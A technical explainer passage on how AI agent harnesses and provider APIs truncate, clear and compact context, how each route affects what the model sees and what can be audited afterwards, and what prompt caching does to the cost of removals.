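# Context removal in AI agents: clearing, compaction and what can be audited afterwards

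## What does an agent's model see, and when is a removal silent?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through tools, for example by searching the web, reading and editing files, and running commands. A long task often produces more text than the model can use well, and sometimes more than it can take in at all, so software deletes or shortens earlier parts of the session while the agent is still working. At first developers wrote that software themselves. Since 2025, companies that sell access to models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have offered to do the removal on their own servers. When they do, the developer's record of the session may no longer match the text that the model read.

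### The agent loop

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so an agent relies on its harness, the program that runs its tools, keeps the history and sends each request to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness puts that message after its standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends everything to the model. The model returns a tool call, a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the call and the file's contents to the history, and sends the whole history again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of a tool call. If the user replies, the harness appends the reply and resends everything from the beginning.

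One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and every result makes the next request longer. Bolin concedes that the data Codex sends therefore grows roughly with the square of the session's length. OpenAI accepts this partly because resending the conversation means its servers need to store nothing between requests, which suits customers who have opted out of data retention. With Anthropic's interface, the client (the application or harness that calls the provider) also sends the full conversation each time by default, according to *Using the Messages API*. The exception is a beta feature called message threads, where the server holds the conversation and the client sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request.

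Models read tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. A token is roughly four characters of English, by the usual rule of thumb, which Docker's agent software guide, *Managing Context & Compaction*, uses for its estimates. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one request, including its output. Instructions, tool definitions, messages, tool results, images and the model's reasoning count towards it. Anthropic's recent models have a window of one million tokens and its older ones 200,000, according to the company's *Context windows*.

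An agent whose history only grows will eventually reach that limit, which is the first reason to remove anything. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's server rejects the request with an error. If the input fits but the answer reaches the limit, newer models stop partway through.

### Quality falls before the window is full

The second reason, which applies much earlier, is that models tend to answer worse as their input grows, an effect practitioners call context rot. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate this effect. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, put the facts first and the question last, and inserted irrelevant text in between. To check that the model could still find the facts, they also had it recite each problem word for word. Llama 3.1 8B, a small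 open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them still fell by 24.2%. Across five models, the losses ranged from 13.9% to 85%. Accuracy still fell when they replaced the irrelevant text with blank spaces, and when they masked it so that the model could attend only to the relevant tokens.

Even then, the effect varied, and the models tested are old. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost one point on the multiple-choice questions, while Gemini gained about six points on grade-school arithmetic.

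The cause is in dispute. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) filled the same positions with either neutral text or statements in the same format as the fact the model had to find, at lengths from 512 to 32,000 tokens. How much attention the model kept on that fact explained 35 to 58% of the variation in its prediction error, while length explained 2 to 8%. The experiments also cast doubt on the masking result. Masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all, so masking itself apparently does damage. The five models tested have only 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the models that run commercial agents.

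The two explanations usually both apply to an agent, because its history grows by accumulating near-duplicates, such as three versions of one file or the results of almost identical searches. But they imply different remedies. If competition between near-duplicates causes the harm, the choice of what to remove matters more than the amount.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the decline in actual agents. The study ran four open models with windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens on three sets of search questions. With nothing removed, the model GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its runs on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, by either giving up or giving a wrong answer after reasoning that admitted unresolved doubt. Models failed in these ways long before the window was full. Harder questions also lead to longer runs, so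 length cannot explain all of these failures. To partly control for difficulty, the study grouped runs by how much of the reasoning consisted of failed attempts, and within a group these failures still generally rose with length. Prompting GLM-4.7 to keep searching barely lowered the rate of these failures, to 57.8%. Summarising the history whenever it reached 32,000 tokens cut the rate to 1.4% and raised accuracy from 33.8% to 49.0%. It also left 41.6% of runs with no answer because they ran out of turns or space, so some of the gain came from letting the agent search for longer.

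In document question answering, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found a median fall of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens across 26 models, though one model did not decline. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, declined less than GPT-5.6 Sol on a retrieval test, according to the company's own figures in *GPT-6 Astra*. As inputs grew from 256,000–512,000 tokens to between 512,000 and one million, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91.5% to 73.8%, while GPT-6 Astra fell from 100% to 96.3%. If Du and colleagues are right that retrieval is easier than reasoning over long inputs, these results do not show that reasoning has improved as much.

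A shorter input does not always improve results. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with a window of 200,000 tokens and with one of a million, on 42 tasks over twelve hours. The larger window stayed ahead throughout, by 5.8 points at two hours and 4.4 at twelve, even though both versions had the same harness and the same workspace for notes. *You don't need long context* (2026) found that a shorter input can help on software repairs in several programming languages. With a limit of 48,000 tokens and summarising from 36,000, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.7 points above its baseline and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.7 points above. With a limit of 16,000, both fell below it. The sensible amount to remove depends on the model and the task, so a default setting may not suit either.

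### Truncation, clearing and compaction

Truncation cuts text by its position. Docker's agent has a setting that drops the oldest messages once the history exceeds a chosen number of messages, but it keeps user and system messages. Another setting caps the length of each tool result. If an agent with a 2,000-token cap prints a huge build log, it gets the beginning and end, with a marker in place of the middle.

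Clearing removes old tool results or old reasoning by a fixed rule. By default, the tool-result rule in Anthropic's *Context editing* starts once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. An agent that has opened twenty files would still see all twenty requests, but the contents of only the last three files. A placeholder would replace the contents of each of the other seventeen.

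Compaction replaces earlier turns with a shorter representation, usually a summary written by a model. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* describes a chat app that holds back the user's next message, has Claude summarise the conversation so far, and then passes on the message with the summary in place of the history. In one of Anthropic's examples for agents, compaction reduces a history of nearly 100,000 tokens to 2,000 or 3,000. The shorter version records that the agent has analysed 52 files and found three outdated dependencies, and that the user likes the executive summary first.

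Truncation and clearing leave the surviving text unchanged, but compaction gives the model new text, which can be wrong. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that was asked to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The summary reduced this to an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the tests failed. About 90% of the compaction failures in the paper's workloads were omissions rather than invented content like this.

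### The transcript, the request and the rendered input

A harness can remove content before it sends a request, and a provider can remove content after receiving it. Establishing what input a model received requires distinguishing three records.

The transcript is the full session history that the client stores. Agno, a framework for building agents, writes it to a database on the developer's side, and nothing that happens on Anthropic's server changes that copy.

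The request as sent is what the client transmits for one step. It is often the transcript plus instructions and tool definitions, but it is shorter than the transcript if the harness truncates the history. With message threads, the client sends only the newest messages, while the model receives the whole conversation.

The rendered input is the exact sequence of tokens the model reads, after every change made on the server. It differs from the client's request even when nothing is removed. Bolin explains that OpenAI's server turns the request into a prompt, sets the order of the opening items and supplies the content of the system message. With two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's server inserts a note after each tool call on how much of the context window remains. Anthropic's server also automatically removes earlier reasoning that a client sends back to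 certain older models.

If the server has edited the prompt, neither the transcript nor the request matches what the model saw at a given step. A developer can usually produce the transcript, and can also produce the request if the harness logged it.

### Silent to whom?

A removal is silent to the user, the client, the model or a later evaluator if nothing that reaches them shows that content has been removed. A later evaluator is any person or program that judges the run from its records. Calling a removal silent is not very informative without naming which of these four it is silent to.

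Suppose an agent uses Anthropic's clearing of tool results, and the server clears eight results totalling 50,000 tokens, the figures in the sample response in Anthropic's documentation. The model gets a placeholder for each cleared result. The client gets both figures in a field of the response, and its own history stays complete. The removal is silent for the user unless the application displays that field. An evaluator who later opens the transcript finds all eight results in full. The removal is silent for the evaluator too, unless the client saved the response field with the messages, because nothing else in the file shows that the model was working without those results.

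A removal can be silent for the client. LiteLLM is a proxy, a program that sits between a client and several providers and translates between their formats. According to LiteLLM's *Claude Code* page, when a request for compaction goes through the proxy to OpenAI, OpenAI compacts the conversation, but the proxy's response carries no block to mark that. The client therefore sends the full history on the next request, and OpenAI compacts it again. The model may be reading a new summary at every step while the client's log shows an uncut conversation.

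A model can also see that something was removed without being able to tell what is missing. In another trace from *Slipstream*, an agent was looking for a first name that fitted a set of clues. It had partly verified Tom, the right answer, and had not yet checked Declan or Brian. The summary listed Declan and Brian as awaiting verification but left out Tom. The agent went on to investigate Declan and never returned to Tom. The summary in the prompt showed the model that compaction had happened, but not that a third name was missing. Chen and colleagues point out that nothing raises an error at that moment, and every later step follows sensibly from the faulty summary.

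A user can sometimes notice a removal more easily than the model can. Docker's terminal interface shows "compacting…" during summarization, and a command displays the latest summary in full, so a user who remembers Tom could notice that he is missing. An evaluator with only the original history would find Tom there, half verified, and could easily conclude that the agent could still see its best lead and ignored it.

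## How does an API clear old tool results and reasoning by rule?

The simplest removal that a provider offers is truncation, which drops the earliest entries in the history. OpenAI's Responses API, through which applications send requests to its models, has a truncation setting with two values, described on the reference page *Cancel a response*. With "disabled", the default, a request whose input exceeds the context window fails with an error. With "auto", the server drops items, such as messages or tool results, from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. The user's original request is therefore among the first items dropped.

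On some models the trimming starts sooner, because OpenAI's server subtracts the model's maximum output from the input limit, even if the client has asked for a shorter answer. A participant in *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gave the GPT-5 models' limits as 272,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. With those limits, trimming would begin at 144,000 tokens, a little over half the input limit.

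Developers in the same thread found cuts that this does not explain. One measured a single block of text with OpenAI's token counter for GPT-5.2 and got 136,958 tokens with truncation disabled but 72,002 with "auto". Almost the same text, split into two equal blocks, was not cut. When the blocks were unequal, the count fell by just enough to bring the longer one down to about 72,000. The setting therefore seems to have shortened any single item above that size, although OpenAI describes it as dropping items once the whole input is too long. These are a few tests of a superseded model, and most used the counter instead of a real request, though the developer who started the thread saw the same figure on a real request.

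OpenAI has described this truncation differently in the past. In *Class Response.Truncation*, an older reference for its Java library, "auto" drops items from the middle of the conversation, which would keep the original request. The behaviour may have changed since then, or only the description may have. Someone who finds "auto" in the log of an old run therefore can't tell from that setting alone which part of the history the API removed.

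### Clearing old tool results

Anthropic's tool-result clearing removes only what tools returned, which in some agents is nearly all of the text. In *Context engineering*, a guide from Anthropic, He (2026) built an agent that compares eight long reviews of organisms used in ageing research. With nothing removed, the prompt reached 335,279 tokens in five steps. The reviews made up 96.3% of it, and the user's request 0.1%.

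A client turns on clearing by naming the rule in its request, and Anthropic's server applies the rule before passing the prompt to the model. The server first compares the prompt with a trigger, which the client can set in tokens or tool calls. The default trigger is 100,000 tokens, as it was in November 2025, so on newer models with a million-token window, clearing starts by default while nine tenths of the window is still free.

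Once the prompt exceeds the trigger, the server clears tool results, oldest first. The `keep` setting determines how many of the most recent tool calls and their results stay (three by default), and the server also keeps every result from tools the client lists under `exclude_tools`. If the client sets `clear_at_least`, which has no default, and it can't free that many tokens, the server clears nothing. This setting exists because each clearing makes the client pay again to process part of the prompt.

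The tool call stays next to the placeholder, so the model can open a cleared file again. If the client sets `clear_tool_inputs` to true, the API also removes the call's arguments, such as a file path or search query. The model may then not know what to request again.

Anthropic's description of the feature does not give the placeholder's wording. LiteLLM, which imitates the rule for providers that lack the feature, uses "[Cleared by context management]". LangChain imitates it in a library that clears results on the client's side, and the example in *Class ClearToolUsesEdit* uses "[cleared]". Neither placeholder describes the missing result's contents or gives its length.

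He considers clearing one of the safest ways to recover space, because an agent that needs a result again can simply repeat the call. That works for a document that stays the same, but not for a web page that has since changed, an earlier version of a file the agent has edited, or a command that should run only once. Anthropic announced the feature as a way to remove stale content, but the rule selects results by age, and an old result can still matter. To protect such a result, a client can only raise `keep` or exempt the whole tool that produced it. Project instructions that the agent reads from a file can also be cleared, because they are tool results too.

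When an agent makes several calls at once, the default rule may clear a result before the model has read it. He's agent opened four documents in its first step, which took the prompt from 1,058 tokens to 166,043. The rule, read literally, would keep three of them and clear the fourth. Anthropic may guard against this, but it doesn't mention an exception. LiteLLM's version guarantees only that it will keep the newest result.

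### A worked example

Suppose an agent's prompt has reached 103,750 tokens. The first 23,750 come before any tool results and include the instructions, the tool definitions and the user's request. Eleven tool results take up 6,250 tokens each, or 68,750 in all. The remaining 11,250 are text between and after the results, such as further calls and the model's messages.

The prompt is over the default trigger of 100,000, so the server keeps the latest three results and clears the other eight. That removes 50,000 tokens and leaves about 53,750, plus a few for the placeholders. Other settings would give the model quite different prompts:

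| Change to the defaults | Results cleared | Tokens removed | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 50,000 | 53,750 |
| `keep` set to 5 | 6 | 37,500 | 66,250 |
| Only the two oldest results come from an excluded tool | 6 | 37,500 | 66,250 |
| `clear_at_least` set to 60,000 | 0 | 0 | 103,750 |
| `clear_at_least` set to 30,000 | 8 | 50,000 | 53,750 |
| The same, in LiteLLM's version | 5 | 31,250 | 72,500 |

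The last two rows differ because LiteLLM treats `clear_at_least` as the minimum size of a batch. Five results are enough to reach 30,000 tokens, so LiteLLM leaves the other three old results for a later request. Versions before 1.109.0 accepted `clear_at_least`, `exclude_tools` and `clear_tool_inputs` but ignored them, so they could clear the results of a tool that the client had exempted. On the usual route to OpenAI's models, those versions dropped the whole clearing rule without warning.

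With Anthropic's version, the client keeps sending all eleven results, so the server must remove the cleared ones from every request. Anthropic does not explain whether the trigger measures the full history or the shortened prompt after the first clearing. If it measures the full history, every later request is over 100,000 tokens, and each new result causes the oldest of the three remaining results to be cleared. If it measures the shortened prompt, the agent can make about six more calls of the same size before the next clearing. Anthropic notes that later requests can reuse the stored computation for the shortened prompt, which fits the second reading better. Anyone trying to work out which results the model had at a particular step needs to know which reading is correct.

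### Clearing old reasoning

Reasoning also accumulates, and Anthropic's API returns it in thinking blocks, encrypted records that the client stores and sends back with later requests. If the client doesn't request clearing, what happens to old blocks depends on the model, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. The server keeps all of them for Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, and every Fable and Mythos model. For earlier Opus and Sonnet models, and for Haiku models up to 4.5, it keeps only the reasoning from the current turn. These older models are being retired. For example, Anthropic's *Release notes* list November 30, 2026 as the retirement date for Sonnet 4.5.

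A turn runs from a user's message to the model's finished answer, including any tool calls in between. Suppose a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model reasons, calls a weather tool, reasons about the result and answers. All of this reasoning stays in the prompt until the answer is complete. When the user then asks about tomorrow, an older model gets the first question, the tool call, the result and the answer, but none of the reasoning. The API leaves no placeholder this time. Anthropic says the server processes the conversation as if the reasoning blocks had never been there, so the model has no sign that anything is missing.

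A client can use a separate rule to keep more or fewer thinking blocks than the default. The rule's only setting is `keep`, which is counted in turns. The rule has no trigger, so it apparently applies however short the prompt is. Agno advises listing it first when combining it with tool-result clearing.

The rule is easy to misuse. If a request includes it without a value for `keep`, Anthropic's server keeps reasoning from only one turn, even on models that keep all of it by default. A developer who adds the rule without `keep` to a request for Claude Opus 5.5, expecting the model's default, would remove all the reasoning from earlier turns. Anthropic recommends setting `keep` explicitly in code that runs on several kinds of model. Developers who do so may still keep less reasoning than they expect, because the turn in progress and turns without reasoning both count towards the number.

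Anthropic claims that keeping old reasoning doesn't reduce a model's performance, but it gives no figures. The claim is hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' finding that context length alone can lower accuracy.

Old reasoning can also disappear when the application switches models. Only the model that produced a thinking block and certain others can read it, and the server drops any block that the new model can't read. On Anthropic's own API, a session keeps its earlier reasoning when it moves from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.1 but loses it when it moves the other way. Some applications switch automatically, for example when a safety filter blocks a request and a second model takes over. The second model may then continue the task without the first one's reasoning, even though the client has sent every block back.

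### The warning before clearing

As the prompt approaches the trigger, Anthropic's API automatically warns the model to preserve important information. The model can then copy it to a memory file, which remains available after the API clears the old results. In the worked example, an agent could note the main findings from its first eight results and look them up later.

For this to work, the client has to include Anthropic's memory tool in the request. Anthropic's *Memory tool* explains that the client also has to carry out the file operations, because the model only generates the tool calls. The model then has to act on the warning, save the right facts and reopen the file when it needs them. Anthropic encourages this by having the API add an instruction to the system prompt whenever the memory tool is present. Under that instruction, the model should check its memory directory before doing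 anything else, record its progress as it works, and assume that it could lose the rest of its context at any moment.

The warning may come too late for an agent that reads a lot at once. In one step, the prompt of He's agent jumped from 1,058 tokens to 166,043, so it was never just below the default trigger. The task instructions would help here, because they tell He's agent to record a note after every four documents, without waiting for a warning.

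When the model writes a note with the memory tool, the text is part of the call's arguments, so it stays in the prompt unless the client has turned on `clear_tool_inputs`. When the model reads the note back, the text arrives as a tool result, which the server will eventually clear unless the client lists the memory tool under `exclude_tools`.

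## How does an API replace a conversation with a summary?

Clearing leaves the messages and most tool calls in the prompt, so a long enough session can still fill the context window. Compaction shortens those too. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all offer it through their APIs, and the same session can leave the model with quite different records depending on the API.

Suppose a company's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every request, tells an agent to work only on a test server. The user writes, "Copy the customer records to the new database, and delete nothing until I confirm." The agent works for several hours, and partway through, its harness adds a tool for looking up support tickets. Finally, the user asks the agent to check the records from March, and that message makes the prompt long enough to trigger compaction.

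### Anthropic's threshold compaction

In Anthropic's first version, the client adds one parameter to its ordinary requests and the server decides when to compact. The default trigger is 150,000 tokens and the minimum is 50,000, according to Anthropic's *Compaction*. Once the input passes the trigger, the server has Claude summarise the conversation, puts the summary in a compaction block, and lets Claude continue from the shortened prompt, all within the same request. The response begins with the block, followed by Claude's answer.

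The client appends the response to its history and can keep sending the whole history, because on later requests the server drops every message before the block. If the session grows long again, the server writes another block, and the model reads only the latest one and whatever follows it.

AWS's *Compaction*, which documents the feature for Amazon's cloud customers, gives sample token counts. In the example, the model reads 180,000 tokens to write a summary of 3,500, then continues with a prompt of 23,000. The customer pays for both steps, but the main totals in the response leave out the summarising step, so a developer who tracks costs from those totals would miss most of the tokens.

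In the example session, the block comes after the request to check the March records, so by default the server drops that request too. The model can then read the request only in its own summary, which will probably mention it because it is so recent, but may not keep the exact wording.

To keep the wording of recent messages, a client can set `pause_after_compaction`. The server then stops after writing the summary and returns only the block. The client adds the recent messages after the block and sends another request, and the model continues from there. Some models tie a thinking block to the history before it. For those models, Anthropic's *Compaction overview* tells developers to remove the thinking blocks from the restored turns or let the API drop them, so those turns lose their reasoning.

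The summary replaces the messages but not the system prompt, so the system prompt's rule about the test server stays word for word. The ban on deleting anything was in a message, so it remains only if the summary includes it.

On models that check whether the earlier conversation has changed, Anthropic tells developers not to change the system prompt during a session and to add later instructions as system messages further down the history. One of its example messages switches the workspace to read-only mode and forbids writing files until further notice. If the server drops every message before the block, as Anthropic describes, it would drop that one too, and the ban would then depend on whether the summary included it.

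### Anthropic's on-demand compaction

Anthropic launched a second version on September 14, 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. The client decides when to compact, and its requests need the beta header `compact-2026-09-04`. Both versions are still in beta, but Anthropic recommends the second wherever it is available.

The client sends the messages it wants to shorten, along with a `compaction` parameter. The server makes one call to the model and returns only a compaction block, without answering the user or continuing the task. In its next ordinary request, the client puts the block first, in place of the messages it covers, and adds any turns it has kept. The server stores nothing between the two requests. The client leaves out the old messages itself, whereas with threshold compaction it can keep sending them and the server drops them.

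The client can therefore keep recent turns word for word by leaving them out of the summary. In the example, the request to check the March records would stay intact, and under certain conditions so could the reasoning in the turns around it. This helps the agent continue its current step, but the user's first message and the ban on deleting anything would still go into the summary. A developer could protect instructions from the start of the session by repeating them in a new message after the block.

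It is unclear how much an agent gains from keeping recent turns. In guidance written before the on-demand version existed, Anthropic recommended summarising the whole session into one message and adding only the next instruction. It claimed this works about as well as more elaborate schemes for most workloads, because Anthropic trains Claude on long tasks in the same way, but it gave no figures.

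On-demand compaction can also run in the background, so the agent can keep working while the model writes the summary, and the client swaps in the block when it arrives. With threshold compaction, the user has to wait for the summary. Developers could already write summaries in the background using their own code. *Session memory compaction* (Shamon, 2026), a recipe on Anthropic's site, shows how to do this in a separate thread before the context is full.

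The block contains a readable summary and a signature, and the client must send it back byte for byte. According to AWS, the server rejects an altered block with an error. So if the summary leaves out the ban on deleting records, a developer can't add it to the block. They can only request another summary or state the ban in a separate message.

A client also has to check that it has received a summary before it discards anything. If the model refuses, reaches its output limit, or gets more text than fits in its context window, the server still reports success but returns an empty response. A client that checks only the status code could delete the old turns with nothing to replace them.

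A session that also uses tool-result clearing is more likely to have this problem. The client can't include clearing rules in a compaction request, and its own history still holds every result the server has cleared. Unless the client removes those results first, the model that writes the summary would get them all in full. That could improve the summary, since it could include details that were no longer in the agent's prompt. But the full history may be too long to summarise, even though the agent has been working with a much shorter prompt.

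The new ticket tool can remain available after this kind of compaction. If the harness added it with Anthropic's feature for changing tools during a conversation and sends that feature's beta header with the compaction request, the block also lists the net tool changes. The server reapplies them when the client sends the block back, so compaction doesn't change which tools are available.

### OpenAI's three routes

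OpenAI offers three ways to compact a conversation, and all of them return an encrypted compaction item. OpenAI describes the item's contents only as key prior state and reasoning, and says the item isn't meant for people to interpret. A developer can't inspect it to see whether it includes the ban on deletion.

The first route resembles Anthropic's threshold compaction. The client sets `compact_threshold` in an ordinary request (OpenAI's examples use 200,000 tokens). When the prompt passes that size, the server compacts the history, returns the compaction item and continues with the answer in the same response. If the client keeps the history, it can then drop everything before the latest compaction item from its requests, which makes them smaller and faster. If the server keeps the history, the client sends only the new message and shouldn't remove anything.

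With this route, the compaction item also carries tools that the harness added during the session through an `additional_tools` entry, so the agent in the example could still look up tickets. The item doesn't carry tools that the client listed only in the request's `tools` field, and the client must resend those whenever the model needs them. For an outside service connected through MCP, a common standard for such connections, the item keeps the service's label, but the client must supply the address and credentials again.

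The first route also keeps any changes the client made during the conversation to how much the model reasons and what format it answers in. The server returns the latest value of each setting in a `configuration_update` entry directly after the compaction item, even if the client changed them at different times.

The second route leaves more of this work to the client. The client puts an item called `compaction_trigger` at the end of an ordinary request, and the server returns a compaction item without the settings or the added tools. In OpenAI's example, a conversation about a trip to Kyoto, the request starts with low reasoning effort, and later entries raise the effort to high, require structured output and add a tool. After the compaction, the client has to send the tool again and restore both settings. If it didn't, the model would presumably go back to low effort and plain text, and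 it couldn't call the tool.

The third route is a separate endpoint, `/responses/compact`. The client sends the full history, which must still fit in the model's window, and gets back a shorter one to use instead. OpenAI's *Compact conversation* describes the result as all of the user's messages followed by one compaction item. OpenAI's general guide to compaction says only that the result can include retained items and that the client should pass it on without pruning it.

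This endpoint doesn't restore added tools, and it rejects any history that contains settings changes. A client that has changed settings must note the latest values, remove the entries that record the changes, compact the rest of the history and then add the values back.

In the example session, the endpoint would keep both of the user's messages word for word, including the ban on deletion. The agent's replies, its tool results and its reasoning would survive only as far as the encrypted item preserves them. Keeping every user message takes up little space in an agent like He's, where nearly all the text comes from tools. The endpoint would save much less space in a chat where the user pastes in long documents, because those are part of the user's messages.

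OpenAI doesn't specify whether the other two routes keep the user's messages in the same way. With `compact_threshold`, the client can drop everything before the item, so any earlier messages that survive must be inside it. Developers who use different routes may therefore get different guarantees about keeping their users' messages.

### Custom instructions

A developer might want to tell the summarising model to preserve particular information. OpenAI used to allow this through an `instructions` field on the compact endpoint, but it has deprecated the field. It warns that on models 6.2 and later, reusing a compaction made with custom instructions can cause the API to drop reasoning items from later turns. OpenAI doesn't explain why or how often this happens. The warning covers GPT-6.2 Astra, the model used in OpenAI's current examples for the endpoint.

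Anthropic still accepts custom instructions in both of its versions. In the on-demand version, they can be up to 16,384 characters long, and according to AWS, a classifier screens them before the model starts the summary. The server returns an empty response marked as a refusal if the classifier flags them, or an error and no summary if the classifier is unavailable. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit custom instructions, but developers using Anthropic's API can at least read the summary to see whether the instructions worked.

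### xAI's version

xAI offers an endpoint with the same path as OpenAI's, `/responses/compact`, and the client decides when to call it. A copy of xAI's documentation from June 2026, published by Tech Dev Notes, describes the result as a single encrypted item, with no user messages beside it. The item preserves system prompts, attached files and earlier reasoning, along with a compacted record of the turns. A program written for OpenAI's endpoint can use xAI's with few changes, but the user's messages would no longer stay in the history as separate, readable text.

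In the example, xAI's version would keep the rule about the test server because it was in the system prompt. The ban on deletion would survive only if the compacted record included it. xAI promises that the model continues as if the full history were still there, but also documents that compaction drops verbose tool output. The model would have to rerun a command to quote a line from an old log, unless that line was in the record.

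The response gives the number of messages compacted into the item. In xAI's sample, 45 messages totaling 12,000 tokens become an 800-token record, plus the system prompts. xAI's client library can also compact a chat in place, which replaces the messages in the program's memory with the encrypted item. If an application uses this method without first saving the messages, it loses its own transcript too.

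### What the summary prompts ask for

In its published default prompt for threshold compaction, Anthropic tells the model that the summary may replace the raw history and is meant to let the model continue the task later. Anthropic asks for "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." but does not mention the user's restrictions or preferences. AWS gives no default prompt for the on-demand version, but its sample summary has the tags that Anthropic's prompt requires, so the two prompts may be similar.

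An older prompt, included in Anthropic's client libraries, was more specific. The libraries could compact a conversation on the developer's side once it passed a threshold, set by default at 100,000 tokens. The prompt asked for a summary under five headings. The first covered the user's request and any constraints or clarifications. The next three covered finished work, discoveries (including which approaches had failed and why) and next steps. The last covered the user's preferences and any promises the model had made.

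Anthropic is moving developers away from this older method. According to Anthropic, the Python library dropped it in August 2026. The TypeScript and Ruby libraries kept it, but Anthropic generally prefers compaction on its servers. A developer who switches and keeps the default settings therefore loses the explicit request for constraints.

The shorter prompt relies more on the model's judgement of what will matter later, though the summaries may not get worse. A capable model may well include an instruction such as "delete nothing until I confirm", and a model with the longer prompt could still leave it out. Chen and colleagues found that most compaction failures in their workloads were omissions, which is a reason to name the most important items explicitly.

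Developers can use the older headings as custom instructions, but custom instructions replace the default prompt instead of adding to it, so it is easy to lose part of the default by accident. One of Anthropic's examples is "Focus on preserving code snippets, variable names, and technical decisions." That sentence becomes the whole prompt, so the model is no longer told to include the current state or the next steps. A safer prompt would repeat everything the developer wants from the default and then add the new instructions.

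### The user's messages in Codex and Claude Code

Many developers encounter compaction only through a coding agent. OpenAI's Codex calls the compact endpoint automatically once a session passes a set length, according to Bolin. If the endpoint still works as OpenAI's reference describes, everything a Codex user types stays in the history word for word, so the user's instructions don't depend on the quality of the summary.

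Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seems to rely on the summary to preserve the user's messages. Unofficial copies of its summary prompt, which users have extracted from the program, instruct the model to list all of the user's messages and to quote directly from the latest exchange so that the agent's understanding of the task doesn't drift. These copies may be out of date. If they are accurate, Anthropic has tried to protect the same information as OpenAI, but a model has to copy the messages out and may shorten or omit some. Instructions that a user types after Claude Code's `/compact` command are added to the prompt, whereas in the API they would replace it.

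Both approaches could preserve the ban on deletion in the example session. With Codex, the software would keep the message, while with Claude Code, a model would have to reproduce it each time the session is compacted.

| API route | What starts compaction | What stays word for word | Can the client read the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, threshold | The server, once the input passes the trigger | The system prompt, and recent turns if the client pauses and restores them | Yes |
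| Anthropic, on demand | The client, with a separate request | The system prompt, and any turns the client leaves out of the summary | Yes, but the client can't edit it |
| OpenAI, `compact_threshold` | The server, once the prompt passes the threshold | Not specified for messages | No |
| OpenAI, `compaction_trigger` | The client, at the end of an ordinary request | Not specified for messages | No |
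| OpenAI, `/responses/compact` | The client, through a separate endpoint | All of the user's messages | No, only the retained messages |
| xAI, `/responses/compact` | The client, through a separate endpoint | System prompts, inside the encrypted item | No |

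## Why has removal moved into providers' systems?

Clearing and compaction can happen outside a provider's servers. Docker's agent summarises its own history, and LiteLLM can clear tool results before it forwards a request. But editing the history well has become harder for clients. Prompt caching makes any change to an early part of the prompt expensive, whoever makes it, so the size and timing of a removal matter. Since the end of August 2026, Anthropic has also checked whether clients have changed the conversation before the model's stored reasoning. Many client edits fail that check, while the server's own edits pass.

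### How prompt caching works

When a model processes a prompt, it calculates intermediate results for each token, which it uses to refer back to that token later. With prompt caching, the provider stores these results for the start of a prompt and reuses them if the next request starts with the same text, so the server only has to process the rest. Agents benefit a lot because each request repeats almost everything in the previous one. In an example from OpenAI, ten requests share a prefix, and caching reduces the total cost of that prefix from ten times the price of processing it once to 2.15 times.

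A server can reuse cached results only up to the first difference between two prompts, because the results for each token depend on all the tokens before it. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a prompt starts with the tool definitions, followed by the system prompt and then the messages. Adding a message at the end leaves the cache usable, but if the client changes one word of the system prompt, the server has to process the whole conversation again. If the client replaces an old tool result with a placeholder, the server has to reprocess everything after that result.

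On Anthropic's API, writing a token to the cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price for five minutes of storage and twice the ordinary price for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the ordinary price on most models. On some newer models it costs less, a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and a fortieth for versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. OpenAI's prices for its recent models are similar. It charges 1.25 times the ordinary price to keep a token for at least thirty minutes and 2.5 times for at least twelve hours. A read costs a tenth of the ordinary price, or a twentieth on four of the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

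### When does a removal pay for itself?

A removal makes later requests shorter, but the server first has to rewrite everything after the edit to the cache. Let R be the number of tokens removed and S the number of remaining tokens that come after the first edit. Let w and c be the prices of writing and reading a cached token, as multiples of the ordinary input price. Text before the first edit costs the same with or without the removal, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

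Without the removal, each request reads R + S tokens from the cache, which costs (R + S)c. With the removal, the first request writes S tokens at a cost of Sw, and each later request reads them at a cost of Sc. The removal therefore adds S(w − c) once and saves Rc on every request, including the first. It breaks even after n requests:

n = S(w − c) / (R·c)

In the earlier example, an agent's prompt has reached 103,750 tokens. The server clears eight of the prompt's eleven tool results, so R is 50,000. The other three results and the text around them make S 30,000. If w is 1.25 and c is 0.1, n is 34,500 divided by 5,000, or 6.9, so the clearing has paid for itself by the seventh request. If the server cleared only the oldest result, R would be 6,250, S would be 73,750, and breaking even would take about 136 requests.

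Those are Anthropic's standard prices. On models with cheaper reads, a removal takes longer to pay off:
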